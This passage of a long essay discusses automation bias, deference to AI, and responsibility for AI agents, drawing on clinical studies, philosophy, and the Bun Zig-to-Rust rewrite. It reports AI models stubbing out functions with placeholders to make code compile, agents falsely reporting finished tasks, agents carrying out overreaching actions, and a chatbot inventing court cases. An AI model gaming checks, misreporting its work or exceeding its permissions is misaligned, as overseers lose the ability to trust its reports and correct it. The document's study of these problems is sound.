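Professionals have more knowledge to draw on than participants solving puzzles, but they also follow wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience only partly protected them. Inexperienced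 radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong, while very experienced radiologists went from 82.3% to 45.5%.

A more recent trial tested whether doctors notice when an AI gets worse. According to Mark Neely's essay on AI governance, *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), the trial appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 and involved 48 physicians who classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers reduced the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them remarked without prompting that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

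If these figures are right, the physicians were still judging for themselves. In the last stage the AI was always wrong, so every correct answer came from a physician who disagreed with it. But many physicians who rejected individual answers apparently didn't conclude that the system was failing. By Neely's account, the laboratory task involved a single skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed more abruptly than most systems would.

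Other studies report much lower rates of harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI assistance in which accuracy declined after AI advice in 0.6% of observations, and only 0.2% met a strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. These figures are compatible with the higher ones because researchers count different things. A doctor who blindly follows a system that is wrong in only 1% of cases will follow a wrong answer in only 1% of cases.

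The table compares this trial with three other studies, including a study of dermatologists, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Harmful or mistaken reliance | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 79.8% | Wrong answers from a chatbot that participants consulted |
| Chanda and colleagues | 35.4% | Cases where the physician was initially right and the AI wrong |
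| Rosbach and colleagues | 7% | All estimates made with AI |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | 0.2% | All observations made with AI |

An employer needs figures like the first two to judge whether its staff will catch the system's mistakes, while a patient needs figures like the last two to judge how likely the AI is to harm her.

### Rejecting good advice

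People can also trust a system too little. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion". People who had seen an algorithm make a mistake tended to avoid it afterwards, even when it clearly performed better than human judgment.

The study by Chanda and colleagues measured both errors. They asked 46 physicians, nearly all of them qualified dermatologists, a total of 736 questions. Each physician first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise their own. The physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

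In 171 cases, the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right. Physicians adopted the AI's answer in 110 of these cases and rejected it in the other 61. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of them. Rejecting good advice therefore led to more wrong answers than accepting bad advice, although physicians made the two mistakes at almost the same rate, a little over a third.

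Whether the physicians kept their own answers was strongly related to how they judged the AI's sources. When the AI was wrong and they thought none of its sources supported its answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the supportive sources at random, so physicians who already found the wrong answer plausible may have been more inclined to see support for it. Still, the result suggests that the physicians were weighing evidence, and that the evidence sometimes misled them.

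Physicians may also have neglected good advice in a study by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Some of the 50 physicians had access to the language model GPT-4 as well as the usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. Some physicians with access may have rejected its good suggestions, but others may not have asked it the right questions.

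Rejecting advice without considering it is as careless as accepting it without considering it. If a radiologist ignores a program's warning because she dislikes computers, and her patient's cancer goes untreated, she can't defend herself by saying she exercised independent judgment. Her view has to be open to correction, including by evidence the system flags.

### Arguing with a chatbot

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how language models respond when users disagree with them. They had 14 models answer questions, then challenged the answers with prepared objections, such as "That's completely false" or "You're not qualified to advise on this". Another language model classified the 32,340 replies.

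The replies validated the user in 85% of cases, for example by apologising or praising the objection, but maintained the original claim in 65%. A third contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those still maintained the claim. A user who reads only the polite opening may therefore think the model has accepted her objection when it has not.

The share of replies in which a model abandoned its claim ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. When challenged on health advice, models referred the user to a doctor or another outside authority in 57% of replies, compared with 6% for factual questions in general.

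Alnasser and colleagues used simulated users, and the classifier agreed with a human expert only 71% of the time about what had happened to the claim. They don't treat holding firm as good or bad in itself, because whether it is good depends on whether the original answer was right.

This is why users learn little from a model's reaction to a bare objection. If Herbert tells a chatbot that it is wrong about April and it agrees, he has learned nothing new about April, since the chatbot may have responded only to his displeasure. If it stands by its answer, he still does not have a second opinion. In *Mata*, ChatGPT assured a lawyer that court cases it had invented were real.

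### Making users think first

Having users commit to an answer before they see the system's, an obvious remedy, did not improve performance in the heart-sound trial, as Neely reports it. In the final stage, physicians who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis with a customised version of GPT, reports more encouraging results for AI assistance. Clinicians scored 9.9 percentage points higher than those using conventional resources when the AI gave the first opinion, and 6.8 points higher when it gave the second. The difference between the two arrangements was not significant, so the trial does not show that either order is better.

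Answering first ensures that the user forms her own view, but not that she will keep it after seeing the system's answer. In Chanda and colleagues' study, all the physicians answered first, and they still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. Answering first may therefore work better against weak bias than against strong bias. It also leaves a useful record. If Herbert has written down why he put April in his top three, his employer can later see that he changed his mind and ask him why.

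Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two other ways of slowing users down. One is a reflection machine, which prompts the user with questions about a recommendation. Herbert might have to consider what the system could have overlooked in April's file, or whether he would accept the same recommendation for a similar applicant from a different college. The machine gives no answer of its own, and Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this leaves him less to defer to.

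They admit that such questions are unsuitable when someone has to decide within seconds, and that answering them may become another formality. They suggest follow-up questions that are hard to predict and depend on what the user has said. These might stop users from pasting the same reply every time, but would also take longer. An official with 58 seconds per case could not use them. The research they cite suggests that reflection can strengthen critical thinking, but that does not show that users catch more mistakes.

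Their other proposal, which builds on work by Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, is to have the system display defeaters. These are reasons to doubt a recommendation, and they come in two types:

- An **undercutting defeater** casts doubt on the basis of the recommendation. It might tell Herbert that the system's data included very few graduates of April's college.
- A **rebutting defeater** is evidence for a different conclusion. If a program diagnoses condition A, it might also show the doctor laboratory results that are more typical of condition B.

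Defeaters have an advantage over general questions because they give the user something specific to check. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters for countering automation bias because these show the user the contrary evidence. This should help someone who would not have looked for it. But a user with strong bias has already seen and discounted such evidence, and may do so again.

Too many defeaters would overload users or lead them to ignore the display, as Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge. Defeaters could also encourage people to reject good advice. A doubt shown beside every recommendation would be little more useful than a general disclaimer. And the system can't show a defeater for a problem that neither it nor its designers have detected, as was the case with Herbert's system.

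The best evidence for any remedy comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, but still accepted more than half of them. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were more discriminating, not just more suspicious. Because they all received both money and feedback, the experiment can't show which helped.

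Jovchevski and colleagues report that Skitka and colleagues reduced both omission and commission errors by telling people they would have to account for their overall performance or accuracy. Making people accountable for other aspects of the task didn't help. An employer that checks only how many files an official has approved can therefore expect little improvement.

Immediate feedback is rare outside a laboratory. A doctor may wait months to find out whether a nodule was cancerous. Neely suggests planting known errors among the recommendations and measuring how many the reviewers catch. This would produce feedback within a day, but the employer would have to ensure that the planted errors never affected a real applicant or patient. The employer would also have to record how often reviewers overruled correct recommendations, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted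 error.

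## Is "the system is usually right" a good enough justification?

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who gives up his own view for what seems a good reason. After studying a patient's X-ray and health information, he suspects that her tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his gives a high-confidence diagnosis that the tumour is benign. He may have disagreed with the system several times before and been wrong. He defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because of the delay in treatment. Without the system, he would have stood by his own diagnosis.

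### Is the radiologist to blame?

Lang and colleagues think the radiologist is not to blame for following the system. To the objection that he should have consulted a colleague or recommended the biopsy just in case, they reply that he knew the system was more accurate than he was and had no way to find out why it disagreed with him. A second radiologist could break the tie for now, but Lang and colleagues doubt that this will work as systems improve, because the biases that misled the first radiologist may also mislead the second.

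They still want the doctor to take responsibility. In their suggested apology, he tells the patient that he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes and did not recommend a biopsy, and that this gave her a false sense of security. He adds that her health was his responsibility and that he is sorry he failed her.

He could say much the same to her family. But suppose her son asks why he thought the tumour was benign. He didn't think so until he saw the system's diagnosis, and he can't say what in the X-ray led to it. Lang and colleagues call this an explanatory gap. The only reason he can give is that the system is usually right.

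### What a disagreement tells the user

To see how good that reason is, suppose a user answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and a system 90% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the user is equally likely to be wrong whether the system is right or wrong.

Suppose a user is right 80% of the time, the system is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9) and both are wrong in 2% (0.2 × 0.1). They disagree in the remaining 26%: only the system is right in 18% of cases (0.2 × 0.9) and only the user in 8% (0.8 × 0.1). So when they disagree, the system is right 69% of the time (18/26).

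If the user always follows the system, she gets 90% of the answers right. If she could settle every disagreement correctly, she would get 98% right, missing only the cases where both she and the system are wrong. Nobody can do that, but she may do better than 90% if she knows when to trust herself. Suppose she is sure of her answer in half the cases and unsure in the other half. She is right in 95% of the cases where she is sure and 65% of the cases where she is unsure, while the system is right in 90% of each.

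| How the user settles disagreements | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always trusts herself | 80% |
| Tosses a coin | 85% |
| Always follows the system | 90% |
| Trusts herself when sure, follows the system when unsure | 92.5% |
| Always picks the right side | 98% |

The gain of 2.5 points depends on her confidence being well founded. If she were right in only 85% of the cases she felt sure about, she would do better to follow the system in those too. The gain also depends on her making different mistakes from the system. If the system erred only on questions that she also got wrong, it would be right whenever they disagreed, and overriding it could never improve the result.

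When a user disagrees with a system that is usually right, she can't tell from its record whether this is one of the cases where it is wrong. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, make a similar point about measures of how well people and AI systems perform together. Calculating such a measure requires the correct answers, so a user can't use it to work out whom to trust when she has to decide.

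If the figures above applied to the radiologist and the system, for malignant and benign tumours alike, he could reasonably have believed that the tumour was probably benign and still recommended a biopsy. If malignant and benign tumours were equally common among his patients, this patient would have had a 31% chance of cancer even after the system contradicted him. If only one tumour in ten were malignant, her chance would have been about 5%. Whether he is to blame for not recommending a biopsy depends on facts missing from the story, such as how often the system had been wrong when they disagreed and how dangerous the biopsy would have been.

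### Should the system's answer replace the user's own reasons?

Philosophers argued about deference to human experts long before they turned to AI. Linda Zagzebski, drawing on Raz's work on authority, holds that when someone is in a much better position to know, that person's judgment should replace one's own reasons. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) calls the corresponding view "AI preemptionism". On this view, a radiologist should set aside his own impression of an X-ray rather than weigh it against an AI system's diagnosis.

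The main argument for this view is that if the system has a reliably better track record than the user, any compromise between them will make her less accurate than deferring to the system would. With the figures above, a user who sided with herself in a random third of the disagreements would fall from 90% accuracy to about 87%. The argument is especially strong when the system has already examined the same evidence. The radiologist's impression of the X-ray is then a second, less reliable reading of the same picture, so there is little reason to give it extra weight.

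Evidence also suggests that people are poor at combining their own judgment with a system's. Ferrario and colleagues cite Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's meta-analysis of more than 100 studies. People with AI assistance often did better than people without it, but on average they did not beat the better of the human and the AI working alone. In prediction tasks they did significantly worse than the better of the two. This supports deferring to the AI only where it is better than the human. The result is also an average, so some teams may have done much better.

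Lange argues against preemptionism on the grounds that even a very good system may lack information that the user has. Because the system is usually right, the user may wrongly assume that it has taken her reasons into account. A failing system may also be harder to recognise than a failing human expert, who may hesitate or contradict himself. The heart-sound trial gives this some support, since most of the physicians did not report that the AI had got worse, even when asked. Finally, a doctor who drops her own reasons about the patient and receives only a verdict has no reasons left.

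Lange's alternative is to treat the system's output as one reason among others, though often a very strong one. In practice the user should follow a system that has earned her trust unless one of four conditions applies:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
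- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

This rule is closer to preemptionism than it first appears. The radiologist is less reliable than the system, so his disagreement alone does not meet the third condition. The fourth condition matters more. If the system examined only the X-ray, and his suspicion came partly from the health information he had collected, he had a reason not to defer. If the system had all the same information, Lange's rule would also have led him to defer.

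The user who trusts herself when she is sure does better than the user who always defers, so she seems to provide the best case for keeping one's own reasons. A preemptionist could reply that the system isn't her superior in the cases she is sure about, so it has no authority over her there. The reply works, but she can't tell which cases those are unless she has first thought about them. This gives Lange's view a practical advantage, because a user who has stopped forming her own opinion won't notice when one of his four conditions applies.

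Lange also expects his approach to keep professionals from losing their skills, but this is less certain. If the system is excellent and exceptions are rare, a doctor may spend years deferring to it and get little practice at the judgments she needs for the exceptions. She might have to read some cases without the system to stay competent.

(He adds that few current systems have the validation and continuing checks that would make them authorities at all. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) goes further and denies that accurate AI systems have expertise, which on its account requires understanding. It allows that a person who has properly mastered such a system can form a hybrid with it that counts as an expert.)

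### Can a track record justify a decision?

When the radiologist made diagnoses by himself, he had the ability and standing to give, in his own name, the reasons for a diagnosis, and to revise it if those reasons failed. He lost this when he deferred to the system, even if he was right to defer. It could be called justificatory authority, though that is not a standard term in philosophy. It goes beyond answerability, because the family can properly ask the radiologist for his reasons even if he has none worth giving.

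A person may have only the ability or only the standing. A junior doctor may understand a diagnosis perfectly but have no power to change it, while the head of her department may be able to change it but not know what it is based on. Neither has justificatory authority over the diagnosis, although they might have it if they worked together.

Whether a track record can provide this authority depends partly on what justification is. According to Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. On this view, the believer doesn't have to know why the process works, so people could have justified beliefs based on eyesight long before anyone understood the retina.

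Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts that knowledge needs reliable sources but thinks the highest kind, reflective knowledge, also requires the knower to have access to the grounds of her belief and be able to assess them. Someone who accepts Pythagoras's theorem only because mathematicians are reliable doesn't have reflective knowledge of it. She would need to follow the proof.

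Nobody has time to follow every proof, and Hila does not object to a commuter crossing a bridge without checking the structural calculations. But he thinks professionals have a duty to apply the higher standard in their own field and to keep evaluating the sources they rely on outside it. On this view, a patient may trust a diagnosis because her hospital is reliable, but the radiologist should understand what the diagnosis is based on.

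It isn't always clear what belongs to a professional's own field. A doctor doesn't have to understand the chemistry of a blood test to act on the result, and reading X-rays might one day be as routine as blood testing. Lang and colleagues also discuss Alex London's observation that doctors already depend on things they can't explain, such as medicines whose mechanisms are unclear. An experienced clinician's overall impression of a patient may also be hard for anyone else to examine. A family that would accept "it looked benign to me" from a radiologist with thirty years' experience would also be relying on a track record.

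Ferrario and colleagues defend computational reliabilism, a more careful version of the reliabilist view that requires much more than a system usually being right. On this view, someone may accept the output of a computational process if the process is reliable for the task. They look for technical evidence of reliability, such as accuracy, typical errors and robustness when conditions change. They also look at whether the system measures what the field cares about, rather than a poor substitute, and whether institutions train users, monitor results and correct mistakes. They apply the same test to a person and an AI system working together, so a patient or regulator can ask whether the whole arrangement is reliable.

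Such evidence matters because a system's average accuracy can hide much lower accuracy for some groups. If a system is right for 63% of patients in a group that makes up a tenth of the total, and for 93% of all other patients, it is right for 90% overall. A doctor who relied on that average when treating someone from the smaller group would greatly overestimate how likely the system is to be right.

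A user who has this kind of evidence can reasonably give her own reason for relying on the system: "I followed it because it was right in 95 of the last 100 disagreements of this kind, and we checked them against biopsies." She can also withdraw her trust if the figures get worse. So a track record can give her some justificatory authority over her decision to rely on the system, but it doesn't give her a reason specific to this particular tumour.

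How much this matters depends on what the decision-maker owes the person affected. A patient who has a blood test mostly wants the result to be correct. April, the applicant whom Herbert's system excluded, has a claim not to lose the job because of her race, and the system's overall accuracy can't show that she didn't. Jovchevski and colleagues would add that when the stakes are high, she is owed a judgment based on her own case. Herbert needs a reason that applies to April specifically, although his dilemma over an unexplained disagreement shows how hard it can be to get one.

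### Asking before the decision

People often offer "the system is usually right" as a defence after something has gone wrong. The philosopher Babushkina thinks the debate about AI focuses too much on that moment. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, she distinguishes responsibility *for* a decision, which concerns its results, from responsibility *in* a decision, which concerns how one makes it. Someone thinking only about the first may ask whether anyone could blame her if things went badly, while someone thinking about the second asks what she needs to know to choose well.

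Babushkina gives the example of a person who wants to adopt an animal for her family but can't see it or a picture of it. She has only a percentage, from an AI system with a "high success rate", for how likely the animal is to be a dog. She does not know that this system, like the one that mistook a husky for a wolf, relies on the snow in the background, so its success rate applies only to photographs composed like those it was trained on.

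If the animal turns out to be a wolf, "I thought it was a dog" explains why she adopted it but doesn't justify her, because it leaves out whether she had good grounds for thinking so. Babushkina concludes that a decision-maker has a duty to evaluate whether an AI output is a good reason to act before acting on it. For the radiologist, this would mean asking whether the system's track record came from patients and scans like the ones in front of him.

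She also says that nobody should rely on AI in a decision without another way to check the truth, unless they accept that they are taking a risk. She argues that the system is not guaranteed to classify a new case correctly, and that a correct belief based on its output is largely luck. Both points seem overstated. A biopsy offers no guarantee either, and when a well-tested system gets a typical case right, that is no more a matter of luck than when a good doctor does. But the adopter does make a mistake, and it is easy to make with real products. A success rate is a reason to trust an answer only if the user knows which cases the rate covers.

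### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, offer a different reason to be dissatisfied with "the AI said so". Their argument starts from the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion, and runs roughly as follows:

1. To assert something is to commit oneself to defending it and to accepting what follows from it.
2. Only someone who can be responsible for what she does can make such a commitment.
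3. Machines can't be responsible for what they do.
4. So machines can't assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.

Brandom illustrates the first step with a two-year-old who walks into a room and says the house is on fire. The child isn't going to grab his favourite toy and run, so he doesn't understand what he is saying.

Sparrow and Flenady go further than their own discussion supports when they conclude that a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for it. They describe a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. The parrot asserts nothing, but someone who knows its habits can infer that something red is nearby, just as she can read the temperature from a thermometer. The squawk is evidence for her, but she draws the inference herself, so she can't blame the parrot if she is mistaken.

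The argument therefore explains who has to answer for a claim better than it explains what counts as evidence. If the radiologist answers a challenge with "the machine said so", Sparrow and Flenady would say he is offering an excuse. To justify himself, he has to give reasons for relying on the machine. They don't insist that he explain how it works. It may be enough that a person with a record of sound judgment has watched it over time and found it reliable.

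A radiologist who has compared the system's diagnoses with 300 biopsy results can vouch for it himself, while one who has read only the brochure can only pass on the manufacturer's word, though doing so may be reasonable. Sparrow and Flenady think people overlook the testimony gap because a designer or regulator has usually vouched for a machine before anyone uses it. The danger is that an organisation will treat its staff as having vouched for outputs they could not assess, and hold them responsible for claims they never made.

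The premises are disputed, since some philosophers think that an AI's sentences have meaning in their own right, and Brandom's theory of assertion has rivals. But the practical difference between a colleague and a chatbot doesn't depend on the theory. When a colleague gives a bad second opinion, the radiologist can ask her to defend it, and the colleague's reputation suffers if she can't. A chatbot can produce a defence on request, but it loses nothing if the defence is bad.

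### When the AI writes the reasons

Many systems now give reasons for their recommendations. For example, Herbert's software might draft a note for April's file: "She has less management experience than the other candidates." If Herbert reads the note, agrees and signs it, does that reason become his own?

It doesn't matter that Herbert didn't write the note. Judges sign opinions that their clerks have drafted, and people take most of their arguments from somebody else. On Sparrow and Flenady's account, Herbert's signature may turn the sentence into a claim, because someone now has to answer for it. But signing takes a second and shows only that he has accepted the duty to defend the note, which he may be unable to do.

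A better test is whether the decision depends on the reason, so that Herbert would reconsider if he learned that April had managed a large team abroad. If he would instead look for another reason to exclude her, or ask the software for one, his decision did not rest on the note. In Babushkina's terms, the recommendation moved him, and the note was a justification he attached afterwards.

An employer could test whether reviewers form their own judgments without waiting for a mistake. It could give some reviewers a fluent rationale for rejecting an application and others an equally fluent one for accepting it. If most reviewers sign whichever version they receive, they are adopting the software's reasons instead of forming their own. In the pair of loan decisions, a model cited the same debt ratio to reject one applicant and approve the other, which shows how easily this could happen.

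Brandom's account suggests a further test, because anyone who asserts a reason has to accept what follows from it. If limited management experience is Herbert's reason for excluding April, he should also exclude the other applicants who have as little. If he finds two of them on the shortlist, he has to drop them, keep April, or explain what makes her case different.

This matters even when the note is true and Herbert sincerely agrees with it. The software may have excluded April because of her college and then cited a fault that he would accept as a reason to reject her. If he looks for weaknesses only in the candidates it rejects, its bias determines who has to meet the stricter standard, even though every reason in the files counts as his own by the earlier tests. To notice this, he has to apply the same reason to every candidate.

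Tests of this kind are imperfect, because an articulate person can defend almost any text after reading it twice, and a skilled clinician may struggle to explain a sound judgment. An employer would learn more from what its staff do when a reason turns out to be false than from how well they explain it. The tests also take time, which a recruiter with 200 files to read in a morning doesn't have.

### Decisions without a correct answer

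A track record requires someone to count how often the system was right. This is possible for a diagnosis once the biopsy results arrive, but much harder for the decisions that follow.

In a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman base their view of the doctor's role on this difference. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases. But they argue that deciding how to treat a patient takes more than finding a correct answer, because it involves choosing which risks the patient should accept. Clinical trials may have studied people unlike her, or measured outcomes that matter little to her. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," they write,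 and someone has to be responsible for that decision.

Two patients with the same tumour might reasonably make different choices. One can't bear the uncertainty and wants a biopsy even if the chance of cancer is 5%. The other is 88, has a weak heart and would rather spend the summer out of hospital. A system that recommended the same thing to both could have an excellent record of diagnosis and still serve one of them badly. Its users could not justify the recommendation by citing that record, because an accurate diagnosis doesn't settle which option suits the patient.

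Parsons and Rodman conclude that the clinician's lasting role is accountability, by which they mean owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision. They think this ownership is real only if she still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. They say that a doctor who must answer for the result, and expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system with nothing at stake.

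This is an argument by two doctors, not a study result, and parts of it are open to question. Having something to lose can improve a decision, but it can also distort one, as seems to happen when doctors refuse opioids to patients with high NarxCare scores because they fear for their licences. An AI system might also become good at asking patients what they care about. A patient also seems to have a better claim than her doctor to decide which risks she should accept. Someone must answer for a treatment, but that does not show that the same person must choose it.

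Still, even though the radiologist had no way to tell who was right about the tumour, he could have told the patient that he suspected cancer, that a system with a better record than his disagreed, and that a biopsy would probably settle it. If she had then decided against the biopsy, he could have told her family that she knew about the disagreement when she made her choice, as well as how often the system was right.

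## Can a user be responsible for what an AI agent does on its own?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, running programs or editing files, and chooses most of the steps itself. Its user may never see most of the decisions it makes, whereas the radiologist who deferred to an AI system made one decision about one patient and knew he was making it.

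*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a research-group leader whose agent manages her correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. She would save little time if she approved every item, but if she only read a summary on Friday, the messages would already have gone out.

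Checking actions one at a time might not help the group leader anyway. Suppose the agent declines meeting requests when the slot is already taken. Each refusal is reasonable, but students tend to ask at short notice, so by the end of the week most of the people it has refused are students. The group leader regards supervising them as one of her main duties, so she would object to this pattern even though she might have approved every refusal in it.

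### Deciding in advance

Most of what the group leader can still know and control is settled before the agent starts, through its instructions, its permissions and the points at which it has to stop and ask. Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which he developed for automated machinery, divides a supervisor's work into planning a task, teaching the plan to the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring becomes less practical as the machine does more by itself, so the supervisor has to rely more on planning, teaching and learning.

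Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. The user writes what they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content:

- the purposes the agent should pursue, and which come first when they conflict;
- the limits on what it may do, and with which data and people;
- the considerations it should weigh when no rule settles a case;
- the conditions under which it must hand the matter back to a person.

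They also require that she can express the agenda as reasons. For example, the reason for the rule "Decline all requests from journalists" might be that interviews take time from research. That matters less when the journalist is an old collaborator writing an article about the group's field, but an agent that has only the rule will turn him away. If he complains, the user can't tell him why the rule applied to him unless she knows the reason behind it.

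Nobody can list every such reason in advance, so the user reads the record of what the agent did and revises the agenda. The group leader may realize only when she reads the week's refusals that she never told the agent how much her students matter.

A written agenda gives her control only if the agent responds to it. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tried to make working agents fail, and some agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. A user who relies on the agent's report would miss this. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should put off using an agent for a high-risk task if it can't meet the requirements they set out.

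Writing rules in advance doesn't guarantee that the user will apply them well later. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants wrote standing rules that allowed an action, blocked it or made the agent ask first. The agent attempted 245 actions that went too far and carried out 148 of them. In 133 of those 148 cases, the agent had asked first, as the rules required, and the participant had wrongly approved the action.

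### When the agent follows its instructions and still does harm

Suppose the group leader tells her agent to keep unpublished work confidential. The agent never forwards a manuscript or mentions a finding, but it adds a line to each meeting invitation about the meeting's purpose. A competitor receives three invitations, works out what the group has discovered and publishes first. Nobody in the group had thought that the invitations could reveal the discovery. A collaborator who has lost the credit for two years' work wants to know who is responsible.

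On Baum and colleagues' account, the group leader is answerable to the collaborator even if she did nothing wrong. They call this strict answerability, after strict liability offences, which require neither intention nor negligence. She might justify herself by showing that the agenda was adequate, or she might admit that it wasn't and offer the excuse that she could not have known. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. The collaborator has standing to ask her for an answer because the duty of confidentiality protected his interests, and he keeps that standing even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent worded the invitations as it did.

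They choose answerability over blameworthiness partly because others can ask the user to defend the agenda if it consists of reasons. If responsibility depended on control over the particular invitation, nobody would be responsible, because the user gave up that control when she delegated the work.

David Shoemaker would object that the group leader isn't answerable either. He holds that a person is answerable only if she had the opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against what she did, and the group leader had no such opportunity. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against this type of harm.

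Much depends on how broadly one describes the type of harm. The group leader could take precautions against leaks of unpublished work, and did, but she could hardly have guarded against a competitor combining three invitations. Any harm belongs to a type that someone could have guarded against if the type is broad enough, so the account needs a limit. Baum and colleagues base the limit on her role, exempting her if it did not require her to guard against that harm. This works fairly well for a group leader, whose duties are familiar, but it is less clear what role someone has when she asks an agent to book a holiday.

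Strict answerability also gives the collaborator less than he may want. He gets an honest account from someone who had a duty to protect him, as the dead child's family does from Kiener's careful lorry driver, but he has nobody to resent. If the same kind of leak happened again, however, the group leader would already know about the invitations, and she would be to blame if she had left the agenda as it was.

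### A million lines of code in eleven days

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and that Sumner was the only engineer supervising the work. He merged the translation after 11 days. It added 1,009,272 lines, more than he could have read in that time even at one line a second without sleep.

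He relied on several other things:

- **Instructions.** He spent about three hours discussing with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, how to translate patterns in the old code, and had it record the results in a guide. Claude also listed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He read over both documents.
- **A trial.** He had agents translate three files before he let them start on all 1,448.
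- **Automated review.** Two other copies of Claude examined each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and their instructions were to assume it was wrong.
- **Tests.** Bun already had a test suite that made more than a million checks and didn't depend on the language of the program. He confirmed that the tests were really running.
- **Samples.** He read "a lot of the code" next to the original, and checked whether the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies.

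When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the instructions instead of the code. For example, when Claude was asked to get the code to compile, it replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders and added long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. His approach is close to the cycle of instruction, inspection and revision that Baum and colleagues recommend.

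These checks give him a better justification than "the system is usually right", because the tests checked the code he was about to merge rather than other cases. The reviewing agents are weaker evidence, because a copy of the same model may share the first one's misunderstandings even if it hasn't seen its reasoning.

The translation introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did. In one, a line of Rust looked almost the same as the Zig original and worked in the version of the program that programmers use for debugging. But the version released to users skipped part of the line, which broke a feature for web developers.

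Sumner knew he was merging code that he had mostly not read and probably contained some mistakes, and he could have refused to merge it. He is therefore directly responsible for taking that risk. He did not know that the merge would break that particular feature, so he is not directly responsible for breaking it, although he is answerable for it. He is also to blame if his precautions were not good enough for a program with 22 million downloads a month. By his account, he seems to have been careful, and he did not treat the merge as a finished release. But his account may be biased because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, and he can count only the regressions that someone has found.

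Most of the people exposed to the risk had not accepted it. Willison (2026) examined a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and concluded that the new version of Bun was already running on millions of devices. If Bun failed, the people using those devices could reasonably ask Sumner or Anthropic to explain why.

Few users have his advantages. He wrote the original version of Bun, and he could use the old program to determine what the new one should do in almost any situation. Someone who asks an agent to build a new program has no such standard unless she writes one. If the agent also writes the tests, they may contain the same mistake as the code.

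### When there is more work than anyone can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double each engineer's output. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI was writing about 90% of new pull requests.

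The company reached its goal after ten months. Pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
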